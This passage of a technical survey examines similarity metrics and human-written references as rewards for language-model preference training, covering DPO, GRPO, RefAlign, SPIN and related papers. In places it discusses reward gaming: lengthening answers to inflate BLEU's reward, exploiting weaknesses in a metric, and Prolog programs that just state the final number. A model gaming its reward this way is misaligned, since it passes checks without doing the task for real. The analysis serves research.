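| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.0% |

Training on BERTScore labels left BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly lowered both measures of recovered information, by 0.007 and 0.003. These decreases could easily be chance. Across five random seeds of the main DPO setup, which used a mixed reward, the improvements in gist and detail had standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.009. The gains from question-based labels are far larger than these standard deviations.

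The training score didn't rise either, so this isn't reward hacking, in which that score rises without a real improvement. The model may already have learned from SFT most of what it could learn from BERTScore, since both reward matching the original token by token. Zhao, He and colleagues conclude that BERTScore alone does not reliably show whether a reconstruction preserves the source's information.

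The researchers also ranked reconstructions by the F1 overlap between their proper nouns and numbers and those in the original, and this second similarity label had an equally small effect. DPO on it raised the overlap only from 0.232 to 0.242, while gist fell by 0.005 and detail rose by 0.003. On texts where both this label and one that averaged the gist and detail scores yielded a usable training pair, they selected the same pair only 14.2 per cent of the time.

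The comparison favours the question-based labels, however, because the test resembles them. Qwen3-32B, with the same prompts, provided both the training rewards and the final gist and detail scores. A model could score higher by learning to write text from which Qwen3-32B extracts good answers. Training on gist questions also raised the detail score, so the model learned more than how to handle one type of question, but Qwen3-32B graded both types.

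Tests with other graders gave mixed results. The researchers tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests and summaries of patients' notes, which were unlike its training texts. They had trained it for four rounds on a mixture of gist, detail and name-and-number rewards. GPT-4.1-mini graded how well the model recovered what a harmful request was asking for, and the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77. Simple rules checked the patients' details, and accuracy on their sex fell from 0.96 to 0.70, the same as answering with no reconstruction. Training on question-based rewards can therefore make a model lose information that the questions rarely cover. The researchers didn't include the BERTScore-trained model in this test.

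The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured how often a judge preferred the answers and the other how much information a reconstruction preserved. Similarity labels may help mainly by steering a model away from obviously bad responses, which are common in open-ended chat. This is a guess, but it would fit the last column of the table, where BERTScore labels removed the few repetitive outputs without improving anything else.

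### Medical reports and summaries

Radiology has many images paired with specialists' reports, so reference answers are plentiful, but new expert judgements are expensive. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen et al., 2024) used such reports to label DPO pairs for two models that describe chest X-rays. For each image, it sampled four reports, scored them against the radiologist's report, and paired the highest with the lowest. The two scorers were BERTScore and GREEN, which uses a language model to find clinically significant discrepancies between two reports.

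In the study, even general-purpose metrics that take little compute, such as BERTScore, could improve the reports. The results show that similarity labels can help in a specialised field, but they don't show how the labels compare with a learned reward model that sees no reference answer, because both scorers used the reference report.

The numbers of ties suggest a weakness in BERTScore. For the first model, GREEN, the clinical metric, gave all four reports the same score for 1.6 per cent of the images, and the researchers dropped those cases. BERTScore gave all four the same score for only 0.04 per cent, so it produced preference labels for most of the images on which GREEN tied. GREEN had a different weakness, which was that models trained on its labels tended to score higher as their reports grew longer, a trend BERTScore did not show.

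Other radiology papers also use more specialised labels. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) uses GREEN to select DPO pairs for reports on CT scans. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) compares generated reports with the radiologist's under several metrics, makes a separate set of preferences for each metric, and repeats the process with the improved model. Both methods still reward closeness to a human report, but with metrics meant to reflect what matters to clinicians.

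Work on summarisation has moved in a similar direction. Liu and colleagues found with BRIO, a ranking method that preceded DPO, that training on either ROUGE or BERTScore rankings significantly improved the model on the metric used for ranking. Similarity labels can therefore teach a model to raise its similarity score, though they failed to in the activation experiment. *BRIDO* (2025) argues that a higher ROUGE score may not mean fewer invented facts. It keeps ROUGE but also rewards a summary for resembling the other candidates, on the assumption that an invented detail is unlikely to appear in most of them. *SCURank* (2026) replaces ROUGE in BRIO with a ranking based on how many important units of content each summary contains.

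*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) trained summarisation models with DPO on a language model's feedback rather than on similarity labels, then measured the summaries' similarity to human-written ones. ROUGE and BERTScore did not differ significantly between models with and without DPO. Together with the drop in BERTScore after training on gist questions, this suggests that a model can change in ways a judge rewards while its similarity score stays level or falls.

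A similarity score can also be used in reverse, to prefer the less similar output. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to produce varied paraphrases for use as training data. It embeds a sentence and five paraphrases, then marks the paraphrase farthest from the original as chosen and the nearest as rejected. The farthest paraphrase is also the most likely to have changed the meaning, so this label may reward errors, whereas ordinary similarity labels may penalise improvements.

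## How does similarity perform as a reward in online reinforcement learning?

In online reinforcement learning, the similarity measure scores new responses throughout training, whereas in the DPO experiments it scored each response once, before training began. Chang and colleagues used 5,000 prompts with eight responses each, so BLEU scored 40,000 responses, nearly all of them from a model already trained on BLEU's scores. If BLEU overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more common, and BLEU then rewards it again. Agreement rates don't test for this, because the models on Chatbot Arena weren't trained to score well on BLEU, so a measure could agree with people on 72 per cent of ordinary pairs and still fail as a reward.

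### BLEU as a GRPO reward

Chang and colleagues had each starting model answer all 50,000 prompts in their pool, then kept the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained on these prompts with GRPO, using four prompts per update for 1,250 updates. For comparison, they ran GRPO with either an 8-billion-parameter reward model or random numbers between 0 and 1 as the reward, and SFT on the reference answers to the same prompts. The table shows the average score on MT-Bench, WildBench and both versions of Arena-Hard.

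| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward achieved 89 per cent of the reward model's gain with Qwen2.5-7B and 61 per cent with Qwen2.5-3B. With Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, but neither produced much gain. The random rewards serve as a control, which the DPO comparison lacked. Other researchers had found that random rewards could improve Qwen models at mathematics, but here they raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four. The BLEU scores themselves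 therefore account for most of the gain.

The comparison with SFT depends on how long SFT runs. One pass over the 5,000 answers takes only about 156 updates. When Chang and colleagues gave SFT the same 1,250 updates as GRPO, it beat GRPO with the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and roughly tied with it on Llama. On Qwen2.5-3B, SFT also beat GRPO with the reward model. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, because the longer SFT run trains on each reference answer eight times, while GRPO uses each answer to score eight responses. Still, plain SFT on these answers roughly matched or beat GRPO with BLEU, and SFT generates no responses during training.

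These results also help explain why BLEU recovered more of the reward model's gain with GRPO than ROUGE and BERTScore did in the DPO study by Shi and colleagues, where the share ranged from 12 to 69 per cent. Shi and colleagues applied similarity labels only after SFT on the same reference answers. Chang and colleagues trained the Qwen models straight from pretraining, so BLEU's gain includes whatever SFT on those answers would have taught. Running SFT before GRPO gave the Qwen models worse results than GRPO alone, whereas Shi and colleagues got better results by running SFT before DPO.

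### The choice of prompts and reference answers

Prompt selection mattered more than the choice between BLEU and the reward model. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores, 40.7 on random prompts and 33.4 on those with the highest scores, which is below the starting model's 34.3. Selection mattered less with the reward model. Qwen2.5-7B trained with it scored 45.8 using the 5,000 prompts that were hardest by the reward model's own ratings and 45.9 using the 5,000 that were hardest by BLEU.

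A likely reason is that a pretrained model often fails to answer the lowest-scoring prompts at all. In one of the paper's examples, the starting model was prompted for headlines about a bio-energy discovery and wrote about counting fruit in Python, with some Korean mixed in. BLEU can easily separate a failure like that from a real answer, but it may be much less useful for choosing between two competent answers.

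Chang and colleagues also varied the reward itself, again with Qwen2.5-7B and the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts.

| Reward | Reference answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Tülu 3 dataset | 45.3 |
| BLEU | Five per prompt | 44.2 |
| BERTScore | Five per prompt | 44.2 |
| Learned reward model | None | 44.1 |
| BLEU and reward model combined | Tülu 3 dataset | 43.9 |
| BLEU | o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU | Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 42.4 |
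| BLEU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| BLEU and ROUGE-L combined | Five per prompt | 41.6 |
| BLEU | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| BLEU | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.6 |

BERTScore and BLEU had the same average score when they used the same five reference answers. Combining BLEU with the reward model had improved agreement with users, but it didn't produce a better model than BLEU alone. The table gives one score per model with no margin of error, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

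The result with Gemini's answers is much harder to attribute to chance. BLEU had agreed with users on 69.5 per cent of pairs when Gemini wrote the reference answers, yet training on them barely changed the average score. The score on the first version of Arena-Hard fell from 16.2 to 10.1, while the WildBench score rose from 51.8 to 61.8.

Length may again be responsible. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, and training capped responses at 512. Against a 670-token reference answer, the brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 300-token response by 0.29 and that of a 512-token response by 0.73. Lengthening a response from 300 to 512 tokens would therefore multiply its score by 2.5 if its n-gram precision stayed the same, so a model can raise its reward by learning to write longer answers that are no better. Chang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

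Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the average score with the reward model from 44.1 to 45.9 but lowered it with BLEU from 45.3 to 44.6. The model may have gradually found weaknesses in BLEU, but the difference could also be due to noise or to easier prompts in the larger set.

### Factual accuracy and human preference

Chang and colleagues checked factual accuracy with VeriScore, a tool that extracts checkable claims from a response and searches the web for support for each one. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support. F1 also accounts for whether the response has enough supported claims, compared with a typical number for that dataset. The table gives F1, with precision in brackets, for versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

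| Questions | SFT | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 (57.2) | 60.7 (56.0) | 60.5 (63.9) |
| LongFact | 81.6 (82.6) | 87.0 (81.6) | 89.0 (84.9) |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 (48.4) | 50.5 (45.0) | 54.2 (49.4) |

The BLEU model had the highest precision on all three datasets, so its F1 scores don't come only from making more claims. Its precision may be higher because BLEU's n-grams include names, dates and figures, so a response that gets them wrong has fewer matches. But the differences from SFT are small on LongFact and AskHistorians, which contributed 100 questions each.

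VeriScore also doesn't measure whether a response answers the question. When asked for the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU model named Kane Tanaka, gave the wrong birth date and wrote that she was still alive in October 2023. VeriScore rejected both claims but gave the model credit for true background facts, such as that she lived through the Second World War.

Two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses, each with one response from the BLEU model and one from the model trained with the reward model. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they hadn't helped set up the task or seen any outputs. Chang and colleagues hid which model wrote each response and removed opening phrases, such as "Certainly!", that could have identified the model.

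The first annotator rated the BLEU response at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the second did so in 52.5 per cent. These figures count every tie in BLEU's favour. The reward model's response won outright in 39 cases for the first annotator and 57 for the second, or 96 of the 240 judgements. Both annotators expressed a preference in only 63 cases, so the other 57 cases each contain at least one tie, and BLEU won at most 87 judgements. The gap between 96 and 87 is too small to show that the reward model was better, but the results don't show that people preferred BLEU either. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

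### How RefAlign works

RefAlign, the method from Zhao and colleagues, uses BERTScore instead of BLEU and a simpler algorithm than GRPO. For each prompt $x$ with reference answer $y^*$, it has four steps:

1. Sample $K$ responses from the current model. The main experiments use $K = 2$.
2. Reward each response $y$ with its length-adjusted BERTScore recall, $R(y) = \left(1 + \frac{1}{C+|y|}\right) R_{\text{BERT}}(y, y^*)$.
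3. Subtract the average reward of the $K$ responses and limit the result to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. This gives the advantage $A(y)$.
4. Change the model in the direction $A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which makes responses with a positive advantage more probable.

With two responses, the advantages are plus and minus half the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 0.60 and 0.50 give +0.05 and −0.05, and rewards of 0.60 and 0.58 give +0.01 and −0.01. GRPO would give both pairs the same advantages. Without a reference policy, only the small learning rate and the limit on the advantage restrain how much the model changes.

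The length factor is very weak. With $C = 40$, the value for general chat, it is 1.0071 for a 100-token response and 1.0023 for a 400-token one. The longer response therefore needs only 0.5 per cent more recall to earn the same reward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the factor had only a marginal effect on response length.

### RefAlign on general chat

Zhao and colleagues trained two chat models on the UltraFeedback prompts. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote three answers to each prompt and chose the best as the reference answer. The DPO and SimPO rows in the table come from the original SimPO paper, where a learned reward model called PairRM labelled the pairs. For the last row, Zhao and colleagues used similarity to label new pairs during training and applied the SimPO loss to them.

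| Training | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| SFT on reference answers | 21.0 | 15.8 | 32.5 | 23.4 |
| DPO, PairRM labels | 26.8 | 16.3 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| SimPO, PairRM labels | 32.1 | 21.0 | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| RefAlign | 31.5 | 18.3 | 38.9 | 29.9 |
| SimPO, similarity labels | 35.9 | 24.1 | 39.3 | 32.9 |

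RefAlign scored higher than DPO on Mistral but lower on Llama. The AlpacaEval scores above are corrected for length. Without that correction, RefAlign scored 47.0 on Llama, well above SimPO's 40.5, because its responses had grown by 23 per cent. On Mistral they grew by 57 per cent. Zhao and colleagues think the use of recall is a likely cause of the longer responses.

The DPO and SimPO models were trained without answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the reward with the benefit of those answers, and it can't show that BERTScore is as good a reward as PairRM.

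The comparison with SFT is cleaner, because both methods used the 70B model's answers. RefAlign scored 10.5 points higher than SFT on AlpacaEval with Mistral and 6.4 points higher with Llama. Chang and colleagues found the opposite for longer SFT on the Qwen models. Unlike Chang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues started from models already trained for chat, so further imitation may have helped less. Shi and colleagues also found, with the same Llama model, that the gain from SFT varies a great deal with the reference answers.

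SimPO uses only the order of the two responses, yet with similarity labels it matched or beat RefAlign in all four columns. As with sequence likelihood calibration, ignoring the size of the difference in similarity did not visibly hurt the results.

### Safety

For safety training, each prompt has two reference answers, one chosen for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. RefAlign computes a separate advantage for each and adds them:

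$$A(y) = A_{\text{help}}(y) + \alpha A_{\text{harm}}(y)$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha = 4$, or 0 when the two reference answers are identical. They started from Alpaca-7B and compared the result with Beaver-v3.0, which had gone through three rounds of RLHF with separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. GPT-4o judged the responses to 83 inappropriate requests, such as how to reveal someone's personal information online. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses against Beaver.

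| Model | Source of reference answers | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | None | 17 / 19 / 64 | 13 / 11 / 76 |
| RefAlign, BERTScore | Original safety dataset | 14 / 11 / 75 | 39 / 17 / 45 |
| RefAlign, BERTScore | Llama-3.3-70B | 48 / 23 / 29 | 49 / 16 / 35 |
| The same with four samples per prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | 43 / 12 / 45 | 42 / 16 / 42 |
| RefAlign, METEOR | Llama-3.3-70B | 29 / 19 / 52 | 34 / 13 / 52 |
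| RefAlign, EmbedLlama | Llama-3.3-70B | 20 / 19 / 60 | 22 / 21 / 57 |

Changing the reference answers raised the share of harmlessness wins from 14 to 48 per cent. With the dataset's own answers as references, RefAlign made the model more helpful but no less harmful. A similarity signal rewards resemblance to a poor reference as readily as to a good one, and Zhao and colleagues give examples of poor answers and labels in that dataset. In one, the response labelled safer gives the speed of sound as "between 20C and 40C". In another, a user asks for their bank balance and both responses invent a figure.

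The win over Beaver is less certain. The model won on 40 of the 83 requests (48 per cent) and lost on 24, a margin that is only borderline significant. When Zhao and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt instead of two, the model lost slightly more often than it won on harmlessness. More samples should give a better estimate of the average reward, so the difference is probably due to noise in either the training or the test.

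They also scored responses to about 3,000 other prompts with the reward and cost models from the Beaver project. On the cost model, where lower is safer, the average was 2.1 for Alpaca, −4.9 for Beaver and −4.2 for RefAlign. On the reward model, which measures helpfulness, RefAlign scored 0.0 and Beaver −0.4. RefAlign's responses fell into two clusters, one of them made up of refusals. Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote the reference answers, often begins its answers to such requests with "I cannot", and the trained model learned to do the same. When the trained model refuses therefore depends on which model writes the reference answers.

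### Confidence

In the third task, the model gives an answer and a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is. RefAlign adds a second reward, which for response $i$ with confidence $c_i$ is

$$R_{\text{conf},i} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i}(c_i - c_j)(R_i - R_j).$$

The total advantage is $A_i + 0.5\,R_{\text{conf},i}$. Suppose one answer has a similarity reward of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9, while the other has 0.5 and 0.3. The ordinary advantages are +0.10 and −0.10. Both answers also get a bonus of $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ because the more confident answer has the higher similarity reward. The totals are therefore +0.16 and −0.04. If the confidences were swapped, the bonus would become a penalty of the same size, and the totals would be +0.04 and −0.16.

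Zhao and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They compared RefAlign with CONQORD, an earlier method that uses a learned reward model.

| Model | TruthfulQA, CONQORD | TruthfulQA, RefAlign | Natural Questions, CONQORD | Natural Questions, RefAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.186 | 0.018 | 0.227 | 0.014 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.494 | 0.016 | 0.292 | 0.021 |
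| Zephyr-7B | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.237 | 0.130 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.023 | 0.145 | 0.028 | 0.254 |

RefAlign had lower calibration error than CONQORD on three of the four models and higher accuracy on all four. The near-zero errors on the Llama models are impressive but hard to interpret. The confidence reward uses only differences in confidence, so adding 0.2 to every confidence wouldn't change it, and it doesn't teach the model the right overall level. Calibration error can also be low even when a model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Llama-2-7B was right on 35.4 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions after training, so it would have had almost no calibration error if it had given a confidence of 0.35 every time.

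### METEOR as a direct reward and as a source of labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that trained translation models on BLEURT rankings, also used a similarity measure to train summarisation models, but only indirectly, in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as showing that METEOR can label data for a reward model but doesn't work as a reward itself. That overstates the result. Models trained directly on METEOR, with either PPO (the standard algorithm for RLHF) or a related algorithm called NLPO, did worse than the indirectly trained models, but that doesn't show that METEOR failed as a reward.

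The method alternates between two stages. In the first, METEOR ranks several summaries of the same text, and a small model learns to give each token a reward between 0 and 1. The token rewards combine into a score $s$ for the whole summary, for example by averaging. Training makes the scores reproduce METEOR's order by maximising

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{s_i}}.$$

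With two summaries, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Yang and colleagues suggest averaging the rewards because a sum of positive rewards would automatically favour longer texts.

In the second stage, the language model trains on the target summary $y^*$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \frac{r_t}{\sum_{t'} r_{t'}},$$

where $r_t$ is the learned reward for token $t$. If the four words of "police killed the gunman" had rewards of 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, their weights would be 0.24, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.36. The model would learn mostly from the content words and very little from "the".

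This second stage is a weighted form of SFT. The language model trains only on the target summary, so it can't increase its reward by generating odd texts that METEOR overrates. The comparison therefore changed the training method as well as the reward, so it doesn't show that a reward model trained on METEOR labels would beat METEOR under the same algorithm.

Giving each token its own reward may have helped too. METEOR gives one score for a whole summary, so the algorithm has to infer which words contributed to it. A later RLHF experiment with PPO and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared token-level rewards with a single reward for the whole response. The token-level rewards led to a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 45.8, against 40.8 for the single reward. Finer-grained rewards may therefore help regardless of their source.

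Chang and colleagues credit BLEU's success as a direct reward two years later to stronger base models, better reference answers and better algorithms. Early attempts to train on BLEU suffered from noisy updates. GRPO and RefAlign compare several responses to the same prompt, which removes differences that come from the prompt, such as a long reference answer that lowers every score. A strong pretrained model produces some good responses from the start, so the BLEU reward only has to favor them.

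The safety results suggest that METEOR isn't always a weak reward. Using it as RefAlign's reward raised harmlessness wins from 17 to 29 per cent and helpfulness wins from 13 to 34 per cent, though BERTScore did better. The implementation Zhao and colleagues used weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, which encourages long responses. Running METEOR under GRPO on the original summarisation task would help separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the measure.

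### An embedding reward for Tibetan

Similarity can also be one part of a larger reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They gave it a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples, then used GRPO with sentence-embedding similarity $s$ to the reference text. The similarity reward has a threshold $\tau$:

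$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

They set the threshold near the level the model reached after SFT. If $\tau$ were 0.56, similarities of 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30 would give rewards of 0.55, 0.20, 0 and 0. The model learns nothing from the difference between the last two, which may be mostly noise. However, a prompt whose responses all fall below the threshold provides no similarity signal.

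Because the embeddings are multilingual, a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese can score well. Zhang and colleagues add a second reward, $R_{\text{lang}}$, which is 1 if the output uses only one script and 0 otherwise. The total is $1.5R_{\text{sim}} + R_{\text{lang}}$. A mixed output can still score higher than a consistent one, although they describe the language check as a hard constraint. For example, a mixed output with $R_{\text{sim}} = 0.8$ gets 1.2, while a consistent output at the threshold, where $R_{\text{sim}} = 0$, gets 1.0.

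They then compared different rewards for translation, using embedding similarity as the test.

| Reward | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| None (after the short SFT) | 0.559 |
| Embedding and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding, no language check | 0.231 |

The test favours the embedding reward because it measures what that reward trains the model to do. The drop to 0.231 without the language check is more informative, because that score is far below the model's starting point.

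On translation, a model trained with SFT on all the data beat the GRPO model on BLEU (0.601 to 0.452) and even on embedding similarity (0.828 to 0.716). GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, preferred the SFT model in 59.2 per cent of comparisons and the GRPO model in 33.5 per cent. On headlines, where many different versions can be good, the SFT model had the higher ROUGE-L, but the judge preferred the GRPO model by 51.2 per cent to 35.1.

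GRPO also preserved more of the model's Chinese. On CMRC, a Chinese reading test, the translation model scored 47.0 after GRPO and 41.8 after SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rewarding meaning instead of exact wording. But SFT ran for three passes and GRPO for only one, and SFT's learning rate was 40 times as high. GRPO may have changed the model less, which could explain much of the difference. An SFT run with fewer passes and a lower learning rate would test this.

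### A similarity reward for Prolog code

When a program can check the answer, a similarity reward is useful only if it measures something the check does not. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve school mathematics problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. Its first set of rewards covers correct answers, syntax and format. A correct answer earns 2.0, a wrong number earns 1.0, and any other program that runs earns 0.5.

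The second set adds similarity to a reference program. The similarity score $S$ averages the cosine between the two programs' sentence embeddings and the share of the reference program's predicate names that the model's program also uses. Predicates are the named facts and rules that make up a Prolog program. The reward is $\max(0.5, 2S)$, so every program with $S$ below 0.25 earns the same 0.5. Raising $S$ from 0.5 to 1 adds as much reward as turning a wrong number into the correct answer.

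The researchers tested both sets with four prompts on 375 problems. The model either submits one program or can write up to 20, stopping at the first that produces a number.

| Prompt | One try, without similarity | One try, with similarity | Multiple tries, without similarity | Multiple tries, with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal template | 77.9% | 80.3% | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| Fixed code layout | 85.3% | 73.6% | 89.9% | 84.5% |
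| Every number as a named fact | 34.4% | 33.1% | 66.9% | 73.6% |
| Review before answering | 74.4% | 79.7% | 88.5% | 88.3% |

In Mellgren and colleagues' table, adding similarity to the reward raised accuracy in three of the eight comparisons and lowered it in five, with an average change of −0.6 points. The largest change was a drop of 11.7 points. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that the simpler rewards were consistently the most accurate. The programs became more similar to the reference programs in seven of the eight comparisons, so the model was learning from the reward.

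The researchers also wanted programs that a person could inspect. Rewarding only correct answers had encouraged the model to work out the solution in ordinary English, then write a Prolog program that did little more than state the final number. With the fixed layout and multiple tries, only 1.6 per cent of programs contained both a rule or fact of their own and an arithmetic constraint. Adding the similarity reward raised the share to 3.2 per cent. A third set of rewards, which counted those elements directly and penalised programs that simply stated the answer, raised it to 89.6 per cent, with accuracy at 83.7 per cent.

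## Can human-written text serve as the preferred answer?

Most of the methods described so far build preference pairs from a model's own responses and use the reference answer only to rank them. Developers can also pair a human-written answer, marked as chosen, with the model's response, marked as rejected. This needs no similarity score, but it assumes that the human answer is better than the model's.

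Human text also has two other uses. RLNVR, a method for writing social media posts, rewards a new post for resembling past posts that did well with readers. Style-imitation methods reward text for sounding like a particular author.

### SPIN

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) introduced SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which starts from a model that has already been through SFT. In each round, the model answers prompts from its SFT dataset. Each training pair uses the dataset's answer as the preferred answer and the model's response as the rejected one. The model then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss (the paper uses $\lambda$ for $\beta$). Standard DPO keeps one reference policy throughout, while SPIN updates it each round to $\pi_t$, the model at the start of that round.

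Chen and colleagues prove that further training cannot lower the loss once the model's responses follow the same distribution as the dataset's answers. At that point, any two texts A and B are as likely to appear with A chosen as with B chosen. If the model shifts towards A so that the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss becomes 1 when A is chosen and −1 when B is chosen, the losses are 0.313 and 1.313. Their average is 0.813, which is higher than the loss of 0.693 if the model stays unchanged.

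The proof doesn't guarantee that training will settle at that point. For this loss, Chen and colleagues show that a fully optimised round would give

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers. Suppose the dataset favours A over B by 60 to 40, while the model gives each an even chance. With $\lambda = 1$, one round takes the model exactly to 60 per cent. With $\lambda = 5$ it reaches 52 per cent, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it overshoots to 98 per cent. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in every round except the last, where they used 5. A low learning rate and only two passes over the data per round presumably kept the model far from the full optimum.

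The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral-7B and used 50,000 prompts. The table shows the model's scores on a six-test leaderboard and on three of those tests separately. Iteration 0 is the first round of training.

| Training | Average of six tests | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
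| One more pass of SFT | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 | 57.9 |
| SPIN, iteration 0 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 |
| SPIN, iteration 1 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| SPIN, iteration 2 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 59.9 |
| SPIN, iteration 3 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 | 58.5 |

More SFT on the same dataset lowered the average leaderboard score, so the rejected responses contributed something beyond imitation. From iteration 1 onwards, SPIN also beat DPO trained on GPT-4's labels. However, GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain, and the leaderboard doesn't measure which answers readers prefer. On MT-Bench, which comes closer to measuring that, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10 by iteration 2.

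Chen and colleagues describe the chosen answers as human, but the answers come from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can improve when trained to prefer a stronger model's text to its own, but it provides little evidence about text written by people.

### Later tests of SPIN

The gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 0.2 in the last. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. They attribute this to the loss function. If the model's response is identical to the dataset's answer, the two log-ratios cancel, and the loss is 0.693 for any policy.

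That argument strictly covers only pairs of identical texts. Chen and colleagues proved that the current model is still the optimum on average when the two distributions match but the texts in a pair differ. But a real training set has a limited number of pairs, and a model can lower its loss on them by memorising which text came from the dataset, which could also explain the decline. SPACE avoids the cancellation by classifying each response separately as real or generated. It did better with 50,000 real answers than SFT did with 200,000.

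*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a second paper with the same first author, reports another problem. Over several rounds of SPIN, the dataset's answers became less probable than the model's own responses, even though they scored higher under the loss. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how much each probability has changed from its starting value. If the log-probability of the dataset's answer rises from −150 to −145 and that of the model's response falls from −80 to −85, the loss improves, but the model is still far more likely to produce its own response. The paper proposes dropping the reference policy and adding a second comparison, between the model's latest responses and those of the initial model.

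SPIN also rejects the model's response when it is just as good as the dataset's answer. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) gives an example from spreadsheets, where SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 return the same result. If the dataset has the first, SPIN trains the model away from the second. *FormulaSPIN* runs the formulas and uses the results to tell real errors from differences in style, but answers to open-ended questions can't be checked this way.

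### DITTO

SPIN needs thousands of answers, but *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to work with fewer than ten, all supplied by one person. The method, DITTO, first fine-tunes a model on the person's texts, called demonstrations, and then samples responses to the same prompts. It ranks the demonstrations above all the model's responses, and recent responses above earlier ones. In each batch of DPO pairs, 70 per cent compare a demonstration with a current response, 20 per cent compare one with an older response, and 10 per cent compare responses from two versions of the model.

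The ranking of versions assumes the model improves in every round, but performance dipped slightly in the second round before rising again.

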